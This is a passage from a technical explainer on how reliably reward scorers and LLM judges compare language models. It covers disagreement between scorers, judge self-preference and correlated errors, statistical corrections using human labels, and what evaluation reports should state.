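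Pooling the models' answers and taking the highest score was slightly worse than using a single model. RoBoN gained 1.8 points at 256 answers, but the standard errors are around one point, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With only four answers, it fell behind the other methods. In that case it picks one of the four by percentile alone, without a usable agreement count.

On two of the five problem sets, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n fell significantly as the number of answers grew, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scorer rates very highly. RoBoN's accuracy also fell, but by less. Frick and colleagues saw a similar decline on a programming test, where many scorers' picks got worse as the number of answers rose towards 32.

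The agreement count works only when two answers can have the same final result. Two poems about a goldfish wouldn't match, so for open-ended prompts RoBoN would have to rely on its percentiles alone. Geuter and Kornhardt suggest measuring similarity in meaning instead, but they haven't tested this.

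## Whether the verdict survives a change of scorer or wording

Suppose a learned scorer compares two models on 500 prompts and puts model A ahead. Rewording the prompts and running the scorer again shows whether its verdicts depend on phrasing. Running a second scorer on the same prompts and answers shows whether the verdict on each pair of answers depends on the choice of scorer. A third check is whether the second scorer also puts model A ahead overall. These checks can give different results. Two scorers that give opposite verdicts on a third of the prompts may still rank the models identically if their mistakes cancel out, as the mistakes of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B seem to have done on Arena votes.

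### The same request in other words

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 scorers and prompted judges on reworded prompts. They took 1,097 prompts on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each in very different styles. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt that the answer suited best, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In a set about armed robbery, for example, a terse legal definition suits someone preparing court documents, while a chatty explanation suits someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. The scorer should pick the answer that suits each new prompt, however the prompt is phrased.

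Zhou and Li's *ranking consistency* is the share of cases in which the four answers rank in exactly the same order under all three wordings of a request. There are 24 possible orders, so random rankings would match across all three wordings in one case out of 576 on average.

| System | Picks the right answer of two | Picks the right answer of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
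| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a standard scorer | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking the four answers together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking the four answers together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, marking each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, marking each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

Rewording the request changed the standard scorer's order in 42% of cases. Even a swap of third and fourth place counts as a change, so a verdict on just two answers would flip less often. Some changes may also be justified, because a few paraphrases may ask for something slightly different. Zhou and Li filtered the paraphrases with an automatic measure of similarity and set a fairly loose threshold.

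Wording probably doesn't explain all of the very low consistency of the large models that ranked four answers together. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before each ranking, and answer order can affect a prompted judge but not a standard scorer.

A scorer can be consistent across wordings and still be bad. One that ignored the prompt would rank the answers in the same order for every wording. It would also put the same answer first for all four requests, so it would be right on a quarter of the requests and exactly half of the pairs. RM-Mistral scored 25.2% and 50.0%, about what a scorer would get by ignoring the prompt or choosing at random. So when a verdict on two candidate models stays the same after rewording, the scorer may just be giving higher scores to one model's usual style, whatever the user asks for.

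### Pairs on which scorers contradict each other

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, went looking for the answers on which learned scorers disagree most. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks to make them less familiar, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten learned scorers then scored every answer. Because scorers have no common unit, Luo and colleagues rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two scorers, they picked the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy,

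$$|d_1 - d_2|$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two scorers' rescaled score gaps. If one scorer puts poem A ahead by 0.4 and the other puts poem B ahead by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.7. Ten scorers form 45 pairs, which gives 450 contested pairs of answers. Claude Sonnet 4, as a prompted judge, decided which answer in each pair was better.

Claude sided with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in 91.6% of its disagreements with other scorers and with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in only 24.9%. When two scorers disagree about a pair, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the ten rates have to average about 50% however good the scorers are (they average 49.9%), and they shouldn't be read as ordinary accuracy figures. The lowest rate means that Claude usually rejected that scorer's choice in its sharpest disagreements with the other nine. The 450 pairs also don't show how often scorers disagree in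 normal use, because each set of ten is the most extreme out of 10,000 possible comparisons.

Three researchers also judged 200 of the contested pairs, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5% of them. Most of these disagreements came from a mistake by one scorer that readers could see, rather than from close calls.

In a less clear case, the prompt asks what will happen if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, but a Skywork scorer chose the shorter one and Claude chose the fuller one. Claude's instructions called for depth as well as conciseness, so a reader in a hurry could reasonably side with the scorer. Luo and colleagues found several cases in which a scorer preferred a short answer to a question that needed detail. This fits Fein and colleagues' earlier finding that some newer scorers have overcorrected for length.

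The contest ranked the scorers very differently from RewardBench 2, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B does much better than its last place here. The winner, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, predicted only 56.6% of Arena's votes. Still, five runs of the contest with different prompts and answering models gave nearly the same order of scorers, while runs that used random pairs of answers varied much more. The rescaling is a weak point because a single extreme score stretches a scorer's range and shrinks the gaps between its other scores. This affects which pairs the method selects.

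### When the judge changes, the ranking can too

The most careful test of whether a ranking of models survives a change of judge used prompted judges rather than learned scorers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* used 4,000 human-voted Arena battles from 2025 between nine candidate models. Five judges from three companies read every pair of answers in both orders, and a battle counted as a tie if a judge's two verdicts conflicted.

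The researchers registered their predictions in advance, although they dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results. They expected the judges to disagree with voters about many individual answers but to rank the models much as voters did. They predicted a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 for the rankings, but the median was 0.67.

| Judge | Agreement with votes (kappa) | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in a different order, of 36 | Clear conclusions that match voters |
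|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column covers the 23 pairs of models that voters clearly separated. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, clearly separated 14 of those pairs but agreed with the voters on only 7 of the 14.

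The two small judges at the top of the table agreed with voters more than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than a casual voter does, but the study didn't test this. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. Nine models are too few to tell from tau alone whether a judge's errors were random or biased.

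The judges' preference for particular companies' models is better evidence of bias. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Luna, though made by OpenAI, scored Anthropic's models 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

Collecting more verdicts from a badly aligned judge didn't help. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts on a pair of models were almost always enough to identify the model that voters preferred. On 16 of the 23 pairs, Luna did not do this reliably at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

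### What a second judge adds and costs

Someone without human votes might accept a conclusion only if two judges from different companies reach it. The study tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters', compared with 90% of those shared by two judges.

The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs of models, including the one they got wrong, so neither improved on the other. Haiku and Luna shared only eight conclusions, of which seven were right. Requiring these two to agree made 88% of conclusions correct, compared with 50% for Luna alone and 96% for Haiku alone, and left 15 of the 23 comparisons undecided. Without human votes, someone who had started with either scorer could not tell whether requiring the other's agreement would raise or lower the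 share of correct conclusions.

There is less evidence on learned scorers, but it supports the same conclusion. In JuStRank, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B ordered about 9% of model pairs differently from Arena, and Eurus-RM-7B about 18%. The two scorers must therefore have ordered between about 9% and 27% of the pairs differently from each other. Changing the learned scorer can thus change the ranking, but these figures don't show whether a conclusion is more reliable when two learned scorers agree on it than when it comes from only one.

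### Twelve judges against one voter

In September 2026, Arena published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which reports that language-model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, a judge with this preference would choose its own in 68%. According to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the analysis had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026. Most of the judges also favoured answers from closely related models. These were prompted judges too. The comparison with voters doesn't establish that the judges favoured answers *because* they had written them. Roytburg and colleagues drew that distinction by swapping in other models' answers.

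The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share tastes that voters don't, or a single vote is a poor guide to which answer most people prefer.

### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement between two scorers is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each scorer picks the better answer 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 58% of pairs and be right on 84% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they will be right only 70% of the time even though they agree on every pair.

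Learned scorers may well make the same mistakes, because many train on the same few preference collections and most start from a handful of base models. If the labels favour lists, agreement among ten such scorers does little to show that a list made the answer better. Luo and colleagues' ranking of ten scorers is limited evidence of this overlap. The three Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers came seventh, ninth and tenth despite having different base models, while the two scorers built on Gemma 2 27B came first and second. Ten scorers are too few to prove much, but a panel of the three V2 scorers would probably be less varied than their names suggest.

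Judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent either. In the judge-swapping study, Haiku comes from Anthropic and Flash-Lite from Google, yet their biases were almost the same. Haiku scored Anthropic's models 0.10 lower than voters did and Google's 0.13 higher, while Flash-Lite scored them 0.11 lower and 0.16 higher. Opus, also from Anthropic, scored Anthropic's models 0.10 higher than voters did.

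A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of a panel. If any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $n$ of them reduces the noise only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between judges is 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.3. The judge-swapping paper cites Kohli's 2026 study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which found that judges made strongly correlated errors when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

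### Or the vote may be noisy

Judges' disagreements with human votes can be correlated even if the judges have no bias. Suppose three judges always choose the answer most readers prefer, and one reader in five prefers the other answer. All three judges will then disagree with a reader's vote 20% of the time. Someone who assumed that their errors were independent would expect all three to disagree only 0.8% of the time, and might conclude that the judges share a serious bias.

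In the judge-swapping study, too, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The researchers caution that noisy votes could explain much of the excess. In comparisons of whole models, which average out the noise in single votes, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. The same reasoning applies to the 60.6% in Arena's study. If about 61% of readers prefer the answer that all twelve judges chose, the judges could be picking the majority's preference every time.

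Noise can't explain everything, though. All five judges in the judge-swapping study scored the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters did, and those averages cover hundreds of battles or more. In Arena's experience, its AutoEval scorer, which is trained on votes, predicts people's choices better than prompted judges do. No scorer can predict random clicks, so voters must have some consistent preferences that the prompted judges don't share. Most likely, noise accounts for many of the disagreements about single answers, and preferences the judges have in common account for their lower scores for particular models.

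Even a ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on a few of them. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Both votes recorded losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to models ranked 43rd or lower, and removing them moved it into first place ahead of another version of GPT-4.

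This is a worst-case test, because the researchers searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Rankings based on prompted judges were about as fragile, since removing nine of 49,938 verdicts was enough to change the leader.

### When a panel helps

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) notes that companies increasingly use language models to evaluate AI systems and often combine several judges into a panel. The judge-swapping results suggest that a panel mainly protects against choosing a bad judge. Picking one of the five judges at random would give an expected tau of 0.66, while the majority vote reached 0.78. The vote did much better than Luna, at 0.17, but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, at 0.89. A panel therefore makes sense when nobody knows which member is best.

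Weighting the members can improve on equal votes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers model } i \text{ to model } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' strengths, and the weight $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply judge $k$ responds to a difference between them. The fit estimates the strengths and weights from the verdicts alone. In one panel of eight prompted judges, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 3.51. If two models' strengths differ by 0.5, the judge with the highest weight should prefer the stronger model 85% of the time. The judge with the lowest weight should prefer it only 51% of the time, so that judge's verdicts have little effect on the estimated strengths.

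On older Arena data with ten judges and 20 models, weighting raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. In the panel of eight, which mixed six weaker judges with two stronger ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. The second result is less convincing because the reference was the weighted method's own ranking from the full data.

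The method works best when some judges are noisy and their errors are unrelated. Xu and colleagues point out that $\gamma_k$ doesn't measure correctness, and that their model assumes independent errors. If eight of ten judges favour bold text and two ignore it, the ranking that best fits all the verdicts will favour models that use bold text, and the two dissenting judges will probably get less weight.

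Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that near-copies don't dominate a panel. This would reduce the influence of the eight judges in the example. But judges can also agree because they are all correct. Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two best judges in their study, agreed on every clear conclusion, so a rule based on agreement alone would have discounted them. Determining whether judges agree because they are correct or because they share an error requires some outside evidence about which answers are better.

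A panel's disagreements can be more useful than its agreements because they show where that evidence is worth collecting. Luo and colleagues had Claude label 4,500 contested pairs and trained a scorer on them. The scorer's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, with gains in mathematics and in handling ties, but it got 5.4 points worse at spotting answers that miss the question. They didn't train another scorer on 4,500 random pairs for comparison, so part of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

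## Checking a scorer's comparison against better evidence

When two scorers disagree about a pair of models, human labels can show which scorer is right, since the scores alone can't. Human labels are expensive, but a small number of them can correct a large number of scorer verdicts.

Suppose a learned scorer ranks model A's answer above model B's on 58% of 2,000 prompts. The standard error is only 1.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain A's lead. Raters and the scorer then both compare the two models' answers to 200 more prompts, drawn at random from the same source. On these 200, A's win rate is 57% according to the scorer and 50% according to the raters. The scorer overstated A's win rate by 7 points, so the corrected figure for the 2,000 is 58 − 7, or 51%.

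Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. With 1 for a win by A and 0 for a loss, $s$ for the scorer's verdicts and $h$ for the raters', the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\bar{h}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

The estimate is right on average however bad the scorer is, because the scorer's bias appears in both averages of $s$ and cancels. Even a program that only counted words could serve as the scorer, though it wouldn't help much.

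Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate. For $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled prompts it equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{D - (p - \theta)^2}{n}$$

where $p$ is the scorer's win rate for A, $\theta$ is the human one, and $D$ is the share of prompts on which scorer and raters disagree. If they disagree on 20% of prompts, the standard error is about 3.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 3.5. So A's apparently decisive lead has become 51% with a margin of 6.5 points either way, and the 2,000 scorer verdicts have added very little. Scoring 200,000 prompts instead would only bring the standard error down to 3.1, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small labelled sample.

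A weight on the scorer's contribution makes better use of it:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \big(\bar{s}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the estimate above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the scorer. In the example, the best weight is about 0.56, which gives a corrected win rate of 50.6%. Its standard error is 2.9 points, the same as 300 human labels would give without a scorer.

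The weight also protects against a poor scorer. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* warns that a corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. With two evenly matched models and the sample sizes above, the unweighted version is less precise once the scorer and raters disagree on more than about 23% of prompts. Athene-RM-70B, one of the better scorers in Frick and colleagues' tests, disagreed with a third of individual Arena votes.

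### What the correction assumes

The labelled prompts have to be a random sample of the prompts in the comparison. If a team labels only the pairs with the smallest score gaps, it measures the scorer's bias only where the scores are least decisive, and the bias on the other prompts could be quite different. The raters must also judge answers from the same model versions that the scorer scored. If a company updates model B between the scoring and the labelling, the 7 points apply only to a comparison with the old version.

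Nor does the correction make the prompts themselves representative. If the 2,200 prompts are all about programming, 51% is an estimate for programming.

Finally, the method treats the raters' verdict as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that raters agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. With one vote per prompt, the method still gives a fair estimate of how often a random rater prefers A, but it needs more labels because the votes are noisy.

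### Why each pair of models needs its own labels

The scorer's 7-point error was measured on one comparison, and subtracting it from later ones can make them less accurate. Suppose someone compares a new model C with B. Raters would choose C's answer 55% of the time, and the scorer, which doesn't overrate C's style, estimates 53%. Subtracting 7 points leaves 46%, which wrongly ranks C below B. CHARM's offset is limited in the same way because it describes one overvalued model.

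A different correction seems to avoid the problem. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, uses two error rates. For a judge that marks single answers right or wrong, $q_1$ is the share of right answers it accepts and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If it accepts a share $p$ of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

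If the two rates depended only on the judge, one set of labels would be enough for every model. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. To test whether the rates depend only on the judge, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $J$ separately for two candidate models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

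| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3 12B's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Favoring models from the judge's own family can't fully explain this, since Mistral's judge showed the same pattern as Google's. When Fiedler applied the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models, a comparison ranked them in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that made the wrong ranking look reliable. The mistake is so large because the correction divides by $J$. When $J$ is 0.1, this multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by ten. In Fiedler's simulations, too, using the same rates for both models could make the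 estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected.

A judge's errors can get worse as the models it judges get better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for a case in which a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100. Model X is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model Y on the same 80 and 10 more. The judge marks X wrong on its 5 extra correct answers and right everywhere else, including the 15 questions that X and the judge both get wrong. X therefore gets 95 marks, while Y, the more accurate model, gets 90. The judge ranks models that improve in this way in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. A learned scorer can also mark down good answers of a kind absent from its training data, although it doesn't compare answers with its own.

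Dorner and colleagues conclude that the bias can vary so much between models that evaluators must estimate it for each new one. At 200 labels per comparison, testing nine models against a common baseline takes 1,800 labels, and comparing all ten models with each other takes 9,000.

Comparing models without labels requires assumptions about the judge. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out how strong those assumptions need to be. A judge that marks answers as good or bad will rank models correctly, given enough prompts, if it does better than guessing and makes errors at the same rates for every model. With three or more grades, those conditions aren't sufficient, even with unlimited prompts. When the researchers varied their assumptions about judge quality on real tests, the rankings held on some, such as GPQA (hard science questions), but not on Omni-MATH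 (competition mathematics problems).

### How many labels a scorer can save

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Arena's AutoEval product, applied the weighted correction to comparisons of language models. It used 3,355 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by both a human expert and GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate against the other models, the correction made the estimate as precise as one from up to 50% more human labels. This gain is similar to the one in the worked example, where 200 labels gave the precision of 300.

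They also corrected Bradley–Terry ratings. The fit minimises

$$L_{\text{human}} + \lambda \big(L_{\text{GPT-4, unlabelled}} - L_{\text{GPT-4, labelled}}\big)$$

where each $L$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss on one set of verdicts. With only 25 expert choices, the corrected ratings were more accurate than ratings from those choices alone, and their margins were narrower. Ratings from GPT-4's verdicts alone tended to overstate the differences between models, as most judges did in JuStRank.

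Half as many labels again is a useful gain, but it's a long way from replacing the raters. Dorner and colleagues show why it is hard to do better. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human ones, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

however many scorer verdicts it uses. The result covers methods that treat the verdicts as plain wins and losses and label prompts at random.

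When the two models are evenly matched and the scorer errs equally often in each direction, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The limit is then as follows.

| Scorer agrees with human labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 67% | 880 |
| 75% | 750 |
| 80% | 640 |
| 85% | 510 |
| 90% | 360 |
| 95% | 190 |

Raising agreement from 67% to 80% is a big improvement for a scorer, but it saves only another 240 labels. The large savings require the higher agreement at the bottom of the table, which scorers may never reach, because even one that always picks the majority's favourite disagrees with some individual voters. Reported savings are consistent with the upper rows. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) needed up to 12.2% fewer human labels with an off-the-shelf evaluator and up to 24.8% fewer with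 one they had fine-tuned.

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that the correction can at most double the value of the labels when the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the new model earns a good mark. Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge marks 85% of its answers correctly. Measuring the model's accuracy depends on finding the 10 wrong answers in every 100, but the judge mismarks 15 of those 100, so its verdicts provide little information about which answers are wrong.

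That theorem often doesn't apply to a comparison of two models, because the scorer can agree with raters much more often than model A wins. In an even contest, for example, A wins 50% of the time, while a scorer might agree with raters 80% of the time. The limit based on correlation still holds. Dorner and colleagues estimated this limit for GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, an older set of prompts with expert choices between models' answers. It was below a factor of two for all six models. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

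Judges have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 93.1% on JudgeBench would allow savings of a factor of almost four if its errors were balanced, compared with 1.2 for Skywork-Reward-V2's 71.1%. But JudgeBench's answers were written by an older model, GPT-4o, so Astra was a strong judge marking a weaker model, the case in which Dorner and colleagues expected large savings. Its accuracy there is weaker evidence of how well it could compare two models as good as itself.

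A learned scorer can be slightly more useful if it reports a probability instead of a win or a loss, since a score gap of 0.1 shouldn't count the same as a gap of 4. Dorner and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it gave each answer. The savings grew for every model tested but stayed below a factor of two for models about as strong as the judge or stronger.

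### What human votes establish

These corrections move the scorer's win rate towards what raters prefer. If raters overlook a dangerous dose of painkiller in a neatly written answer, the corrected win rate will not reflect that error either.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should first ask whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then which style people prefer. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is wrong but still better than "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. People can usually judge for themselves whether an answer follows the instructions and which style they like, but on a hard proof or a long program, a voter in a hurry may choose the answer that looks more plausible or is longer.

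JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and program tests. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one to the same question, which gave 350 pairs. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, they differ less in style, as in RM-Bench.

The five learned scorers tested in 2024 chose the right answer between 59% and 64% of the time, and on programming four of the five scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. The best prompted judge, OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, reached 81%. The five scorers were among the leaders on RewardBench, an easier test of preferences and correctness, where top models by then scored up to 97% on the reasoning questions. Their high scores there did not show how often they missed a mistake.

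Tan and colleagues also asked whether judging an answer is easier than producing one, which matters for Dorner and colleagues' limit. Judging was no easier overall. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, but guessing would get half of the pairs right. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics (75% against 59%) and harder in programming (60% against 74%). These are old models, and the pattern may have changed.

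Arena has better evidence than JudgeBench on how often voters choose the wrong answer, because JudgeBench tests judges and scorers, not voters. In July 2026, Arena launched an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its software takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps those that someone could check on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider difference counts as a stronger win.

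The rating fit then minimises, apart from a small technical penalty,

$$(1 - w)\, L_{\text{votes}} + w\, L_{\text{facts}}$$

with $w$ set to 25%. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it gets a tie when they are true overall and a loss when they are false, so a model never loses the factual comparison by saying nothing. The votes are there to punish a model that never says anything.

Arena checked more than two million claims this way. In the main text ranking, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If false claims were spread randomly across answers, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Models' popularity with voters had a weak positive correlation with their factual accuracy. As the ranking gave more weight to facts, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models mostly rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell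 or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped heavily. So a scorer that predicted Arena's votes perfectly would still be a poor guide to which model gets its facts right.

The fact-checks aren't a perfect standard either. AI agents do the checking, and they cover only claims with an answer on the web, so a flawed proof can pass. Every claim counts equally, so recommending a fatal dose lowers an answer's average as much as getting a publication date wrong. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking pedantic and gives this as a reason to keep the weight at 25%. If only facts counted, a short answer that is entirely true would beat a far more helpful one that is 90% true, though most people would want the second unless the stakes were very high.

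The right weight depends on what the reader needs, so no calculation can settle it. Someone choosing a model for medical questions could instead collect labels for the same 200 prompts from both users and doctors, and correct the scorer's win rate separately with each set. If A wins 51% by the users' labels and 42% by the doctors', the two numbers are more useful than any average of them. The same arithmetic can also be used to correct a win rate based on user votes, with the doctors' labels taken as the truth. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limits they describe apply to crowdworkers as much as to language models.

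### What a report should state

A reader who sees only "A beats B on 58% of prompts" can't tell whether A's lead is real or comes from the scorer's bias. A usable report on the worked example would contain something like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems | Exact versions, dates and settings of A, B and the scorer, and any base model or training data the scorer shares with A or B |
| Prompts | 2,200 from users' questions about tax, with the number dropped and the reason |
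| Verdict rule | Higher score wins, no ties |
| Uncorrected result | A wins 58% of 2,000 prompts |
| Human labels | 200 prompts chosen at random, three accountants each, majority verdict on which answer is more accurate |
| Agreement | Scorer matched 87 of the 100 verdicts for A and 73 of the 100 for B |
| Corrected result | A wins 50.6%, 95% interval 45% to 56% |
| Length | Average length of each model's answers |

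The agreement line needs both numbers because an overall rate of 80% can be misleading. If raters preferred A on 80% of prompts, a scorer that always chose A would reach that rate without reading the answers. Here the two numbers also show that the scorer is biased toward A, because it missed 27 of B's wins and only 13 of A's. Fiedler recommends publishing the equivalent figures for each candidate model, with their margins of error, whenever a correction uses error rates from another model. If the margins are wide, a difference near zero is weak evidence that the rates are the same.

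The interval has to include the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the large one. Leaving out the labelled sample's uncertainty would shrink the margin here from almost 6 points to about 1, and readers would mistake 50.6% for a precise measurement of a tie. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that most studies that use a language model as a judge give no interval.

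Researchers should also report which decisions they made after seeing results. Someone who tries four scorers and three ways of combining the gaps has twelve chances to find a lead for A. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* is a good example. Its researchers froze the prompt, the sample and the analysis code before they collected the main verdicts. When they later departed from this plan, they published the date of each change, what they had already seen, and which predictions the change could affect.
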